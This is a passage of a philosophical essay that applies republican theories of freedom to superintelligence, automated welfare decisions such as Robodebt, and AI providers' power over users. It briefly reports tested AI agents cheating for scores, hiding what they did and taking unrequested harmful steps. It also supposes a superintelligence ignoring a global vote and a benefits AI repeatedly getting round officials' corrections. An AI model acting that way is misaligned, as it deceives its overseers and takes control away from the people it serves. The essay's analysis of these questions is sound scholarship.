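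Luck finds support in Anca Gheaus's work on raising children. Gheaus argues that raising children without any domination would deprive them of things that matter more, including good care and intimacy. She concludes that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but not give up the power altogether. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. He doesn't claim that adults are like children or that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

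The story about the aliens supports less than it seems to. The basic liberties in Pettit's theory are choices that everyone can make at once, so they don't include a right to exterminate others. The aliens' freedom counts too, and stopping the attack protects it. Humanity is unfree in the second future because the same AI could prevent anything else people did, and nobody could make it answer for its decisions. Luck compares an AI that can never oppose people with one that nobody can control. He leaves out an AI that could stop an attack but had to answer to a court of humans and aliens. Perhaps no court could control a superintelligence. People might then have to accept a master to prevent an atrocity, but having a master would still be a loss.

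The analogy with parents has limits as well. Parents lose most of their power when their children grow up, and until then the law and the neighbours restrain them. A superintelligence's power over people might last for ever.

If Sparrow keeps all the premises, he seems committed to saying that people should not want God to exist. Some atheists would happily agree, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from a theory about good government. He could give up the second premise, because people can want freedom very much and still accept some domination for the sake of something else. This would hardly weaken his position, since he claimed only a "strong reason" to stop the research and conceded that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. Luck's numbered version turns that strong reason into a conclusive one.

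Luck has to give up the idea that people should want to be completely free of masters. He doesn't recommend a friendly superintelligence, which he says may be very bad for other reasons, and he isn't confident that it would be the right kind of agent. The two philosophers agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but disagree about whether this would make its existence bad and how much could make up for it.

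In a short response, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. The second case seems more likely. An agent that optimises freedom interferes only for the right reasons, but people who could not follow its reasoning could not tell whether its reasons were right. They would have to trust it, as a slave has to trust his master.

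The same difficulty affects more open defences of giving power to AI. In a comment thread on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant favours handing over power only if people first make AIs that are smart, reflective and virtuous. Another worries that conspirators could manipulate a whole parliament of AI models. Even if the AIs were virtuous, people would need a way to find this out before the handover, and a remedy in case they later found they were mistaken.

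### Each person or all of humanity

Sparrow and Luck usually write that the AI would dominate "us" or "humanity". It isn't obvious that humanity can have a master in its own right, because no organisation makes decisions for it as a government does for a country. Pettit is willing to assume that if the domination of a collective body matters, it matters because of its effect on the body's individual members. This assumption is easy to accept when those individuals suffer, but harder to apply if everyone is well treated and humanity as a whole can no longer change course.

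Imagine that a superintelligence runs the world's factories, power stations and armies. Everyone has enough money and can say what they think, move house or change jobs. In a worldwide vote, four-fifths of people choose to stop the building of data centres and leave the land wild. The AI thanks them for their views and carries on building, because it has worked out that they will be glad of the data centres later.

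In the most likely version of this world, the AI dominates each person in the ordinary way. If it can ignore several billion voters, it can also silence a critic or confine her to her town. It doesn't want to, but she can then act as she likes only because the AI lets her, which isn't liberty. Pettit's assumption causes no difficulty here, because each individual has her own complaint.

Suppose that an AI controls only large decisions about what gets built, while human police and courts protect everyone's daily liberties and the AI has no power to overrule them. The loss of control is then purely collective. For Pettit, this loss matters even though each voter had only one share in several billion of the control, because his test is whether citizens together control the power that sets the terms on which they live, not whether any of them has the deciding vote. An AI that can flood a valley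 or end an industry sets those terms, and the people who live in the valley can make the same complaint as the subjects of an unelected government. Gädeke's argument about dominated states supports this answer, since outsiders who control a people's political order have power over its members.

Surprisingly, a householder with a new prison behind her house might have better reason to put it down to tough luck under a kind superintelligence than in any existing democracy. Pettit means his tough-luck test to measure how well shared control is working, so he can still say that she is unfree. But a system could apparently pass without giving people any control, so the test is a poor one for rulers that are reliably kind.

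Some decisions, such as whether human beings should ever settle near other stars, might not affect any living person's basic liberties. If people voted to go and the AI refused, Pettit's assumption implies that they would have lost little or no freedom, but many people would feel that the loss was enormous. They may value humanity's self-government for its own sake, which a theory about individuals can't fully explain. Or they may be thinking of later generations, who would live on terms that no human being had chosen or could change. Because those generations would also be made up of individuals, this second reason explains much of the feeling without treating humanity itself as a victim.

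### The dispute of November 2026

People in the AI industry have begun to argue about these questions in public. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent "AI God" to rule people permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome but could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that this one was better than everyone dying.

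Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this outlook the "silent consensus". In an October lecture at Harvard, he said that people in the industry share it because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's. This resignation differs from Luck's position, since Luck asks whether people might reasonably want a benevolent master, while the resigned think they will get one whether they want it or not.

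The argument became a dispute between companies on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compared this to letting self-driving cars drive once they are safer than human drivers.

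Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many other cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

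Other executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that people will be like pet Labradors to a superintelligence, which is close to what Minsky said in 1970. But Musk has also backed technology to boost the human brain so that people keep an advantage.

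Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he used the same words as Altman, calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He had a mixed view of letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, which he thought could save many lives. He would accept limits on AI that builds new AI systems with too little supervision, and a slower pace where people needed time to adapt to losing jobs.

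Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing.

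Amodei's stated position is close to the republican one, since he rejects even a ruler who would govern more efficiently. Altman and Wang also reject a handover. The companies' leaders therefore disagree in public mainly about which tasks AI should do without supervision and about one another's sincerity.

For a republican, whether an AI is governing or doing a task matters less than whether people can take the decision back. A city that lets AI drive its buses can return to human drivers if it keeps some drivers and the legal power to cancel the arrangement. An AI that distributed incomes would control people's access to material resources, which is a basic liberty, and would dominate them if they could not change how it did so. Deriving its decisions from human values would not be enough to prevent this, because a benevolent dictator could do the same. AI could also come to govern without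 anyone deciding that it should, by taking on one useful task after another until it ran the economy, the police and the development of its own successors.

A superintelligence with authority that nobody could revoke would be a master even if the whole world had voted to give it that authority. A man who sells himself into slavery has a master from then on, however freely he signed the contract. The voters' grandchildren would also live under the superintelligence, without having agreed to it.

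## The view that machines have no will and so cannot be masters

Sparrow's warning about superintelligence assumes that a machine can be a master. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that the software governments use today cannot be one, because a master subjects other people to his will and software has no will. Letting software make official decisions could therefore make people freer, because it would leave fewer decisions to officials, who do have wills.

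They use "rule by automation" to mean any system that replaces human judgement in administering the law, enforcing it or deciding cases under it. Their argument doesn't depend on the kind of technology, so it applies both to a camera that tickets drivers who run a red light and to an algorithm that decides who gets bail.

### Officials with room to choose

Somebody has to decide which law applies to a case, what it means and what it requires. Republicans value the rule of law because it restrains officials, but an official who interprets a vague rule escapes some of that restraint. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of police who may search people on "reasonable suspicion". Suppose all citizens had an equal say in adopting this standard, for reasons everyone can accept, and anyone can contest a search. Because the standard is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer's judgement.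 The person searched still depends on the officer's will, whether the officer means well or badly.

Pettit thinks officials can have such discretion without dominating anyone. He requires that any state power be under popular control and that people have the right to contest its decisions. In *On the People's Terms*, he also asks that people have good reason to trust the officials and that the laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram object that people still depend on an officer's will even when the officer is trustworthy, and that governments find this kind of trust hard to earn. Pettit could answer that some discretion is unavoidable, since citizens would dominate one another if nobody enforced the law. Sparks and Jayaram reply that discretion is avoidable if a machine can apply the rules.

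On this view, a machine is better than an official because it isn't an agent and so cannot dominate anyone. It also applies the same rule every time, so people who know the rule can plan their lives around it. And it has no moods, so nobody needs to flatter it.

This standard is much stricter than Pettit's. It implies that people are dominated wherever an official has discretion, however good the checks on him are. Judges who hear appeals have discretion, and the people who write the machine's rules have even more.

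### The people behind the software

Critics can therefore say that an automated system merely carries out the will of whoever designed or installed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that laws can also be tools of a government's own power. Even then, they say, general rules laid down in advance are better than case-by-case decisions. They quote Lovett's point that people under public rules at least know where they stand and, if they obey, needn't curry favour with the powerful.

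Most republicans want more than predictability, so Sparks and Jayaram add three conditions. The people's representatives, or officials they appoint, must adopt the system. Citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A government's system could meet these conditions, but a bank's lending software typically meets none of them and just carries out the bankers' will. If citizens appeal to a human being, discretion returns at that stage, which may be a reason to automate appeals too. Sparks and Jayaram think that automating only the first decision would still help, because a decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it.

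If this reply is right, a machine's lack of a will shows at most that the machine is not itself a master. The bank's software has no more of a will than the government's, yet the bank still dominates its customers. Control over the rules protects people in the government's case.

Other critics say that domination doesn't require a will. Gädeke thinks it can consist in norms that give some people a lower standing. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao similarly thinks that the main wrong of slavery is that the law ranks the slave below his master, not that the master has the power to interfere. If they are right, replacing officials with machines wouldn't necessarily reduce domination.

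Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation also promotes equal standing. They rely on Gowder's account of the rule of law, which requires officials to use force only under a good-faith reading of existing rules, to explain those rules and hear arguments about them, and to draw no irrelevant distinctions between people. They argue that software cannot act in bad faith and that its designers can limit it to acceptable factors. They add that Kolodny sees an advantage in inherited laws because nobody living is the social inferior of the dead, and that nobody is the social inferior of a machine either.

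They barely address Gowder's demand for explanation, which many automated systems are worst at meeting. Limiting the factors a system considers may not be enough either. In Maas's bank example, a postcode looks harmless, but the software can use it to repeat old patterns of refusal.

### Nobody to blame

Sparks and Jayaram admit that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. One explanation might be that a machine never has to live under its own decisions, but judges rarely end up in the position of the people they sentence either. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it is enough that judge and defendant could have changed places. Sparks and Jayaram doubt this, because rulers chosen by lottery in childhood to rule for life could also have changed places with their subjects.

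Sparks and Jayaram suggest that people can judge a human official in return. They can blame or resent him, and he may feel it. In a caste system, part of the lower castes' inferiority is that they aren't supposed to reproach the upper ones. People can complain about a machine's decision, but it makes little sense to resent the machine, which bears them no ill will. They could blame its designer, but he is far from the decision and may honestly say that nobody could have foreseen it. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters, since society isn't like a marriage and being able to complain may be enough.

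For a republican, the loss may be more practical than they suggest. An official who has to face the people he harms has a reason to ask whether the rule is right. Their resentment is a weak check on power, but automation removes it and may not replace it with a stronger one.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about 2015 to 2019, was rule by automation in Sparks and Jayaram's sense, although a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that it was "not technically an AI system". The scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could therefore seem to have been earning while claiming.

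Officials had averaged incomes before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information, according to the royal commission that investigated the scheme, as reported by the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The government planned to apply the new scheme to more than 850,000 possible overpayments from 2010 to 2013. Caseworkers lost most of their discretion, but ministers and senior officials could still choose what counted as evidence of a debt and whether to continue when people objected.

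The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), put these debts at a minimum of A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

People could contest a debt before a tribunal, and many won. But a win protected only that person's money and didn't change the rule for anyone else. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme continued even after many rulings rejected the use of averaging. To address this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that senior officials be told about significant rulings and that the tribunal publish them.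 It also recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear path to review, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts.

Sparks and Jayaram could fairly say that Robodebt failed their conditions, but it still exposes a weakness in their claim that fixed rules help people plan. The government chose its rule before it sent the letters, but years after it had paid the benefits. A student who worked part-time in 2011 could not have planned around a calculation method that became routine in 2015.

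Few people would call the software the master here, since the government chose the method and kept the money. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million under it, according to SBS. The headnote of the court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) lists both ministerial incompetence and "knowledge of or reckless indifference to" the scheme's unlawfulness. The difference matters a great deal for blame but less for domination, because an incompetent government has as much power over a claimant as a malicious one.

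### A discretion that the software left out

A second Australian case is harder for both sides. Jobseekers there have obligations such as attending appointments and applying for jobs, and they can lose their benefits if they repeatedly fail to meet them. Until April 2022 the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who kept failing without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", so that officials could consider whether a penalty was appropriate. The government gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

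According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the software, and officials went on recording only whether a jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. If a jobseeker at the last penalty stage had none, the system cancelled their payment at once. It unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024.

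Sparks and Jayaram's reasoning implies that Parliament had made jobseekers less free by making them depend on an official's willingness to spare them, and that the software protected them from this dependence. That is hard to accept. Officials could have abused their discretion, but published criteria and a right of appeal could have controlled it. The software, however, kept enforcing a rule that the people's representatives had repealed.

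It isn't obvious whose will the software carried out. The department's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Australian law treats the computer's decisions as those of the department's secretary, so people know whom to sue, but that doesn't show that anybody decided to be harsh.

On Pettit's account, nobody has to have decided this. A dominator must know that it has power but need not know about every use of it, and the department knew that its system could stop people's payments. Parliament had tried to check this power by ordering the secretary to issue a framework to protect people who used the digital services, covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. The Ombudsman found that the secretary had not done so more than three years later. The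 department has since promised to remove automated decisions where the law requires it and to compensate people, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

### What a dominator has to be

These systems were simple enough that nobody needed to ask whether they were agents. The question matters more for newer AI, and Pettit's definition of an agent is less demanding than the word "will" suggests. In Pettit's 2026 paper, an agent is a system that can reliably achieve some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Some agents make plans as they go, like a local council that does whatever seems best for public safety. Others only follow ready-made plans, like a team of lifeguards who know what to do when a swimmer gets cramp. Both kinds can dominate people. The lifeguards would dominate everyone on the beach if they had unlimited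 power to decide who was fit to swim.

This definition doesn't include consciousness, feelings or a body. Benefits software that responds to each kind of case in a set way looks a little like the lifeguards. The clearest difference is that the lifeguards know they could keep someone out of the water on a whim. The software has a record of a jobseeker's appointments but doesn't represent its own power over her, so it doesn't meet Pettit's condition that a dominator must know what it can do.

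Pettit already accepts that some agents aren't human beings. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and the philosopher Christian List argue that an organised group can be an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class of students who all despise their professor. They could drive him out if they all chose to, but they aren't a group agent unless they have organised themselves to act together. A company is organised in this way, so it can be a master although it has no brain. Someone who thinks machines can't be masters may reply that a company's will comes from the people in it. Companies do differ from machines in this way, but the defender of this view still has to show why the difference matters to the people under the company's power.

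Kolodny, by contrast, holds that people can be inferior only to other human beings, which rules out companies and states as superiors, as well as machines. Pettit explains that Kolodny regards ranking an individual below a collective body as "a kind of category mistake" and traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. On this view, when a state refuses someone a benefit, she can be inferior only to the officials who decide on its behalf.

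### Whether AI systems are agents

Agency may not be a matter of yes or no. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, measures it along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness means seeking or maintaining some state of affairs in many situations, as a chess program does and a pocket calculator does not.
- Autonomy means starting to act without a prompt, and learning about the world instead of relying on what a designer built in.
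- Efficacy means changing the world without a human go-between.
- Planning means taking steps for the sake of what they make possible later.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons, which may require beliefs and an ability to reflect on those reasons.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. The Australian benefits software could stop someone's income with little human help, but it did no planning. ChatGPT, as Dung describes it, can produce only text, and only in response to a prompt. Newer AI agents can work for hours and use other programs by themselves, so they score higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning. Dung doesn't say how much of each a master would need. Pettit's conditions seem to require goals, the ability to affect people, and enough self-knowledge to recognise that ability. They don't obviously require reflection on whether one's reasons are good, since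 many human masters have dominated others without it.

The philosopher Christian List (2024) says in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and desires. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, he says, we should ask whether we can explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation works just as well. A very complex AI might pass if there were no other practical way to explain its behaviour.

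List doesn't think it matters that such an AI runs on deterministic circuits, since human choices also depend on cells that make no choices. He also doesn't think free will requires consciousness. An AI that acts only when someone prompts it may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He compares AI systems with companies, which economists routinely explain as agents that choose between options. But free will in this sense would not make an AI morally responsible, because responsibility also requires an ability to think about right and wrong.

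Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI has even the basic agency of a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems only pursue objectives that come from their designers and training, so their goals are more apparent than real.

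Where an AI's goals came from may matter for whether it deserves blame or respect, but it seems to matter less to the people in its power. A company can be a master even though its founders wrote its purpose into its charter. Formosa and colleagues, who believe current AI cannot revise its basic values, could reply that a company's directors can rethink its purpose. But a company that could never change its charter might be an even worse master, because nobody could reason with it.

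Under List's test, an AI would apparently stop counting as an agent if engineers found a simple mechanical explanation of it, even though it could still do everything it did before. List can reply that being well explained as an agent is evidence that a system is one, not what makes it one. That saves the theory, but the test's result would still depend on how much engineers understand.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes it harder to say that the most capable AI systems only do what their operators tell them. Developers and outside testers reported AI agents that cheated to get a good score, concealed what they had done, or took harmful steps nobody had requested in order to finish a task. Some changed their approach when they met an obstacle, which is easier to explain as pursuing a goal than as a fixed response. Many of these cases came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and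 the AI was often using forbidden means to pursue a goal it had been assigned. There is therefore good evidence that AI systems can act against their operators' wishes, but much less evidence that they have lasting purposes of their own.

Pettit's definition of an agent doesn't require lasting purposes. Sparks and Jayaram also allow for this kind of system. They say in a footnote that their claim about blame would be false for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, though in 2022 they considered this remote from present concerns. Their claim that a machine cannot dominate also assumes that machines have no such will.

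### One refusal, made three ways

Suppose a man with a bad back applies for a disability benefit that he needs to pay his rent. He gets a letter saying his condition isn't serious enough.

In the first version of the story, a clerk wrote the letter, and the law leaves it to her to decide what "serious" means. Pettit would say that she dominates the applicant to the extent that nobody can effectively check her, so a quick appeal to an independent tribunal would remove most of the problem. Sparks and Jayaram would say that some domination would remain even with the appeal, because his claim still depended on her will. Kolodny would ask whether the applicant is the clerk's inferior. He might not be if she had to justify her decisions to the public and the same rules applied to her. Gädeke would look beyond the clerk and ask whether society treats benefit claimants as less trustworthy than other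 people. Dung and List have nothing to add here, since everyone agrees that a clerk is an agent.

In the second version, the ministry pays a firm whose AI model scores each application, and the ministry refuses everyone below a certain score. This arrangement is plausible, since private companies already make some decisions about Australian jobseekers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) covers, among other things, the government's oversight of these companies.

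Pettit would say the firm dominates the applicant if it knows it can change the scoring and nobody can effectively stop it. The ministry dominates him too if it can set the pass mark as it likes. If the firm sold a general-purpose model and has no idea that the ministry uses it for benefits, it has the means to interfere but not yet the power. This protects the applicant poorly, since the firm might find out at any time. Sparks and Jayaram would also blame whoever controls the scoring, unless the system met their conditions. If it did, they think he would be freer than he was under the clerk. On Kolodny's view, he could be the inferior of the executives and officials who make the decisions, but not of the firm or its model. Gädeke might find systemic domination if the model had learned from years of records in which officials disbelieved people like him.

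A model that only scores applications is probably not a master on any of these accounts. Dung would rate it low on autonomy and planning, and List would have little reason to treat it as making choices.

In the third version, an autonomous AI system runs the whole benefits programme. It sets its own standards to stay within a budget. Officials have told it to be more lenient about back injuries, but it has repeatedly saved the money elsewhere in the same group of claims. The officials could switch it off, but that would stop everyone's payments, so the applicant can hardly count on them to do so.

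If List is right about agency, this system is probably an agent. If it also recognises that it can refuse the applicant and that officials can't reliably correct it, it is his master by Pettit's definition. Sparks and Jayaram would have to agree if the system had something equivalent to a will. Dung would rate it high on autonomy, efficacy and planning but might doubt that it acts for reasons, so the verdict would depend on whether a master must act for reasons. Kolodny would say the applicant is under an alien power and is nobody's inferior in this decision, unless other people still shape it. On Gädeke's view, the applicant could suffer systemic domination if his society accepted that claimants have no right to an answer.

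If Formosa and colleagues are right, the system isn't an agent, so on Pettit's account it can't dominate anybody. Like the translator whose trade AI changed, the applicant would still have a claim on whoever can put things right. But the officials may no longer be able to, because they can't steer the system.

His better complaint is that the government had earlier used its power to put his income under the control of a system it couldn't correct. Whether or not the system is now his master, the government was his master when it made that choice, unless the law or the voters could have stopped it.

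## The view that unused power takes away no freedom

A machine could run a country's benefits system fairly for decades, even if no official could correct it. If the machine counted as an agent, Pettit would say the claimants were unfree the whole time. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of his main liberal critics, disagree. They think a power takes away very little freedom if its holder is very unlikely to use it.

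Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, explain why it is unfair to describe liberals as caring only about interference that actually happens, as republicans sometimes do. Liberals such as Carter and Kramer hold that the more likely other people would be to stop a person if she tried to do something, the less free she is, whether or not she ever tries. They also count combinations of actions. An employee may be able to criticise her boss, and able to keep her job, but unable to do both. She has lost that combination even if she has no wish to criticise anyone.

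This covers most of the cases that republicans use. A slave who avoids interference by flattering his master, or because the master is in a good mood, has lost many combinations of actions and is likely to suffer interference later. Carter and Kramer can therefore call him unfree, and explain his anxiety, without saying that the master's power itself takes away freedom.

### Ten years with one provider

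Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the company will cut off the bookkeeper whose AI assistant reads her mail and applies for jobs on her behalf. If the risk stays the same and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, her chance of keeping the account for ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, and her chance of losing it in that time is about 9.6%.

On Carter and Kramer's view, this is roughly how much freedom she loses if her plans need the account for a decade. For a job application that takes a month, the risk is below 0.1%, so she is almost as free to make it as anyone else. Carter and Shnayderman allow the loss to be described in two ways: either she is slightly less free to carry out each plan, or she is simply free or unfree to carry it out and the probabilities affect only her overall freedom.

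Her loss of freedom could be greater than the 1% risk suggests. Suppose the risk is that low only because she never complains about the company in public, and would rise to 20% a year if she did. She would then have about an 89% chance of losing the account within ten years. She could complain or probably keep the account, but she could hardly expect to do both. Carter and Kramer would count this as a serious loss of freedom, even though the company has done nothing and she may have no complaint to make.

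Pettit would want to know where the 1% risk comes from. If the company can cut her off whenever it likes, it dominates her, and reducing the risk to 0.1% would not change that. If it first needs the approval of an independent tribunal that applies published rules, and she has a proper say in those rules, the same 1% might involve no domination, even though the company would still interfere with some users. According to a theory based on probability, she is equally free under both arrangements.

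Suppose her brother uses another provider, whose owner is not restrained by any law or contract but would never cut anyone off unfairly, whatever they said about him. The yearly risk is one in 100,000, or about one in 10,000 over ten years. Carter and Kramer would say the brother is virtually as free as someone with a legal right to his account. Pettit would say he is less free than his sister would be under the tribunal, although her risk is about a thousand times as high.

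Many people would rather have the brother's account, and Pettit can allow for this. In his 2024 chapter on republican freedom, he treats non-interference as a recognisable ideal too, one that can decide between two systems that do equally well on domination. But he ranks it below non-domination, and the example of the brother and sister shows how much safety someone might have to give up under that ranking.

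### How kind a company can be

Carter and Shnayderman doubt that anyone is in the brother's position. They say a slave could be virtually as free as other people only if his master were extremely unlikely to interfere with him whatever he did, to sell him or give him away, or to die without having arranged for his release. Yet for some reason the master would also have to be unwilling to free him now. They call this "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

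It is even less realistic for a company, whose kindness depends on people who can leave. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the brother's provider will change hands within ten years, and a 25% chance that the new owner would then cut him off. That alone gives him a 5% risk of being cut off, 500 times the risk under the present owner. Twitter, for example, changed a lot for its users after it was sold in 2022. So on the probability view, a user with a well-meaning provider may still have lost a noticeable amount of freedom.

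Kramer draws the practical conclusion from this that the best way to make abuse of power unlikely is usually to stop people from accumulating power. Republicans would welcome that conclusion, so he and Pettit could both support a law giving users a right of appeal.

They would support it for different reasons. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, notes that the two theories might lead to the same judgements because they describe one thing in two ways, or because they describe separate things that tend to occur together. If the second is right, checks on AI companies are a means to freedom, and a company could in principle answer a complaint by showing that it hardly ever cuts anyone off. On Pettit's account, no record of good behaviour would answer the complaint. Even on the probability view, a good record may prove little about unusual circumstances. Windsurf's past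 access to Claude, for example, was a poor guide to what happened after the press reported that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

The probability view better explains why the same power can take more freedom from some people than from others. Carter and Shnayderman compare two people living under the Patriot Act, which widened the American government's powers of surveillance and detention after the September 2001 attacks. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota. Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics. Officials are far more likely to use the act against Musa, so he has lost more freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from the political scientist Ian Shapiro, in which a playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children but only ever picks on the black ones.

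An AI company might likewise suspend people who write in Urdu much more readily than people who write in English. Pettit can say that it dominates the Urdu writers more, because he thinks domination is greater when the powerful party finds it more congenial to intrude. But this makes domination depend on the company's attitude again, and if hostility makes domination worse, goodwill should make it milder. Lovett denies that self-restraint reduces domination at all. Pettit's more flexible position seems better, but it means that the brother's kind provider dominates him only slightly.

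### Keeping the powerful sweet

Pettit's main reply to the probability view is that people can't become free by getting their jailer to like them, just as Berlin's prisoner can't become free by learning to like prison. If a low chance of interference were enough for freedom, a slave could become free by charming his master, and an AI user could become free by praising her provider.

Carter and Kramer have a good answer to the objection that, on their theory, a user can gain freedom by flattering the company. Flattery lowers the risk of interference only for people who keep flattering, so a user who relies on it loses the option of speaking frankly while keeping her account. On their theory, she loses that option even if praising the company comes naturally to her.

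The remaining case is the brother, who doesn't need to flatter anyone. Pettit says he still depends on his provider's goodwill. In the 2026 paper, Pettit separates the concern that interference may happen, which varies with its probability, from the concern that somebody has the power to interfere, which stays the same however small the probability gets. According to Goldwater, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Carter and Kramer concede that on their view a slave's exposure to interference is contingent. Pettit thinks slavery must involve unfreedom by its nature.

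There may be no further argument to make here. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, warns of a standoff over words and gives an example in which only the word order changes. Saying that the master won't interfere but could seems to describe a slave's predicament, while saying that she could interfere but won't seems to describe a free man.

The republican can at least point to a difference that exists before anything goes wrong. If the tribunal's rules protect the bookkeeper, she can demand her account back, while her brother could only ask for his. A liberal may reply that this is a difference in their legal rights, and that we add nothing by calling it a difference in freedom. The two could still agree that the brother lacks something he would have reason to want, which is most of what he needs to justify a complaint against his provider.

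### If anyone could gang up on anyone

A second criticism is that republicans find domination almost everywhere. Carter and Shnayderman imagine a man, Mark, who naps while his wife is within reach of a kitchen knife. She could kill him, so a theory that counts every possible constraint implies that he already has no freedom, and that stabbing him would take none away. They are criticizing a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, which keeps the republican concern with possible interference but drops the condition that the power must be arbitrary. Pettit keeps that condition, so he can say that Mark is safe enough because his wife couldn't kill him with impunity. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who could delete the bookkeeper's account but would lose his job and face prosecution.

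The law gives less protection against large numbers of people acting together. In 2011 Keith Dowding described how, for any person at any time, some set of other people could stop her from doing a given thing. He called this the coalition problem. If that is enough for domination, everybody is always dominated, and complaining about AI companies in particular would be pointless.

List and Pettit reply that, on their account of group agency, a mere collection of people can't dominate anyone. This doesn't weaken the complaint against AI providers, since a company is an organised body. It also explains why users don't dominate a company merely because they could all cancel their subscriptions on the same day.

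Simpson thinks Pettit can't use this answer, because Pettit's account of democracy depends on unorganised people having power. On that account, citizens control their government partly because it knows they might resist through protest, disobedience or, in the end, revolution, and they don't have to form an organised body first. Simpson compares them to strangers on a beach who can link arms to reach a drowning swimmer. None of them could save him alone, but together they have the power to save him even before anyone moves.

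He then considers this kind of power over an individual. In his example, any two of three masters could overpower a slave. One is eager to attack and the other two are kind. The slave is plainly at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could change her mind and join in. Simpson asks why it should matter if the third becomes kind too. The slave would still have reason to stay on good terms with them, and nothing external would stop them from attacking.

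His real-life version is a Dalit, a man from the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose the villagers all come to reject caste, and he stops thinking about them. Only their convictions have changed, and Pettit says good character does not protect against domination.

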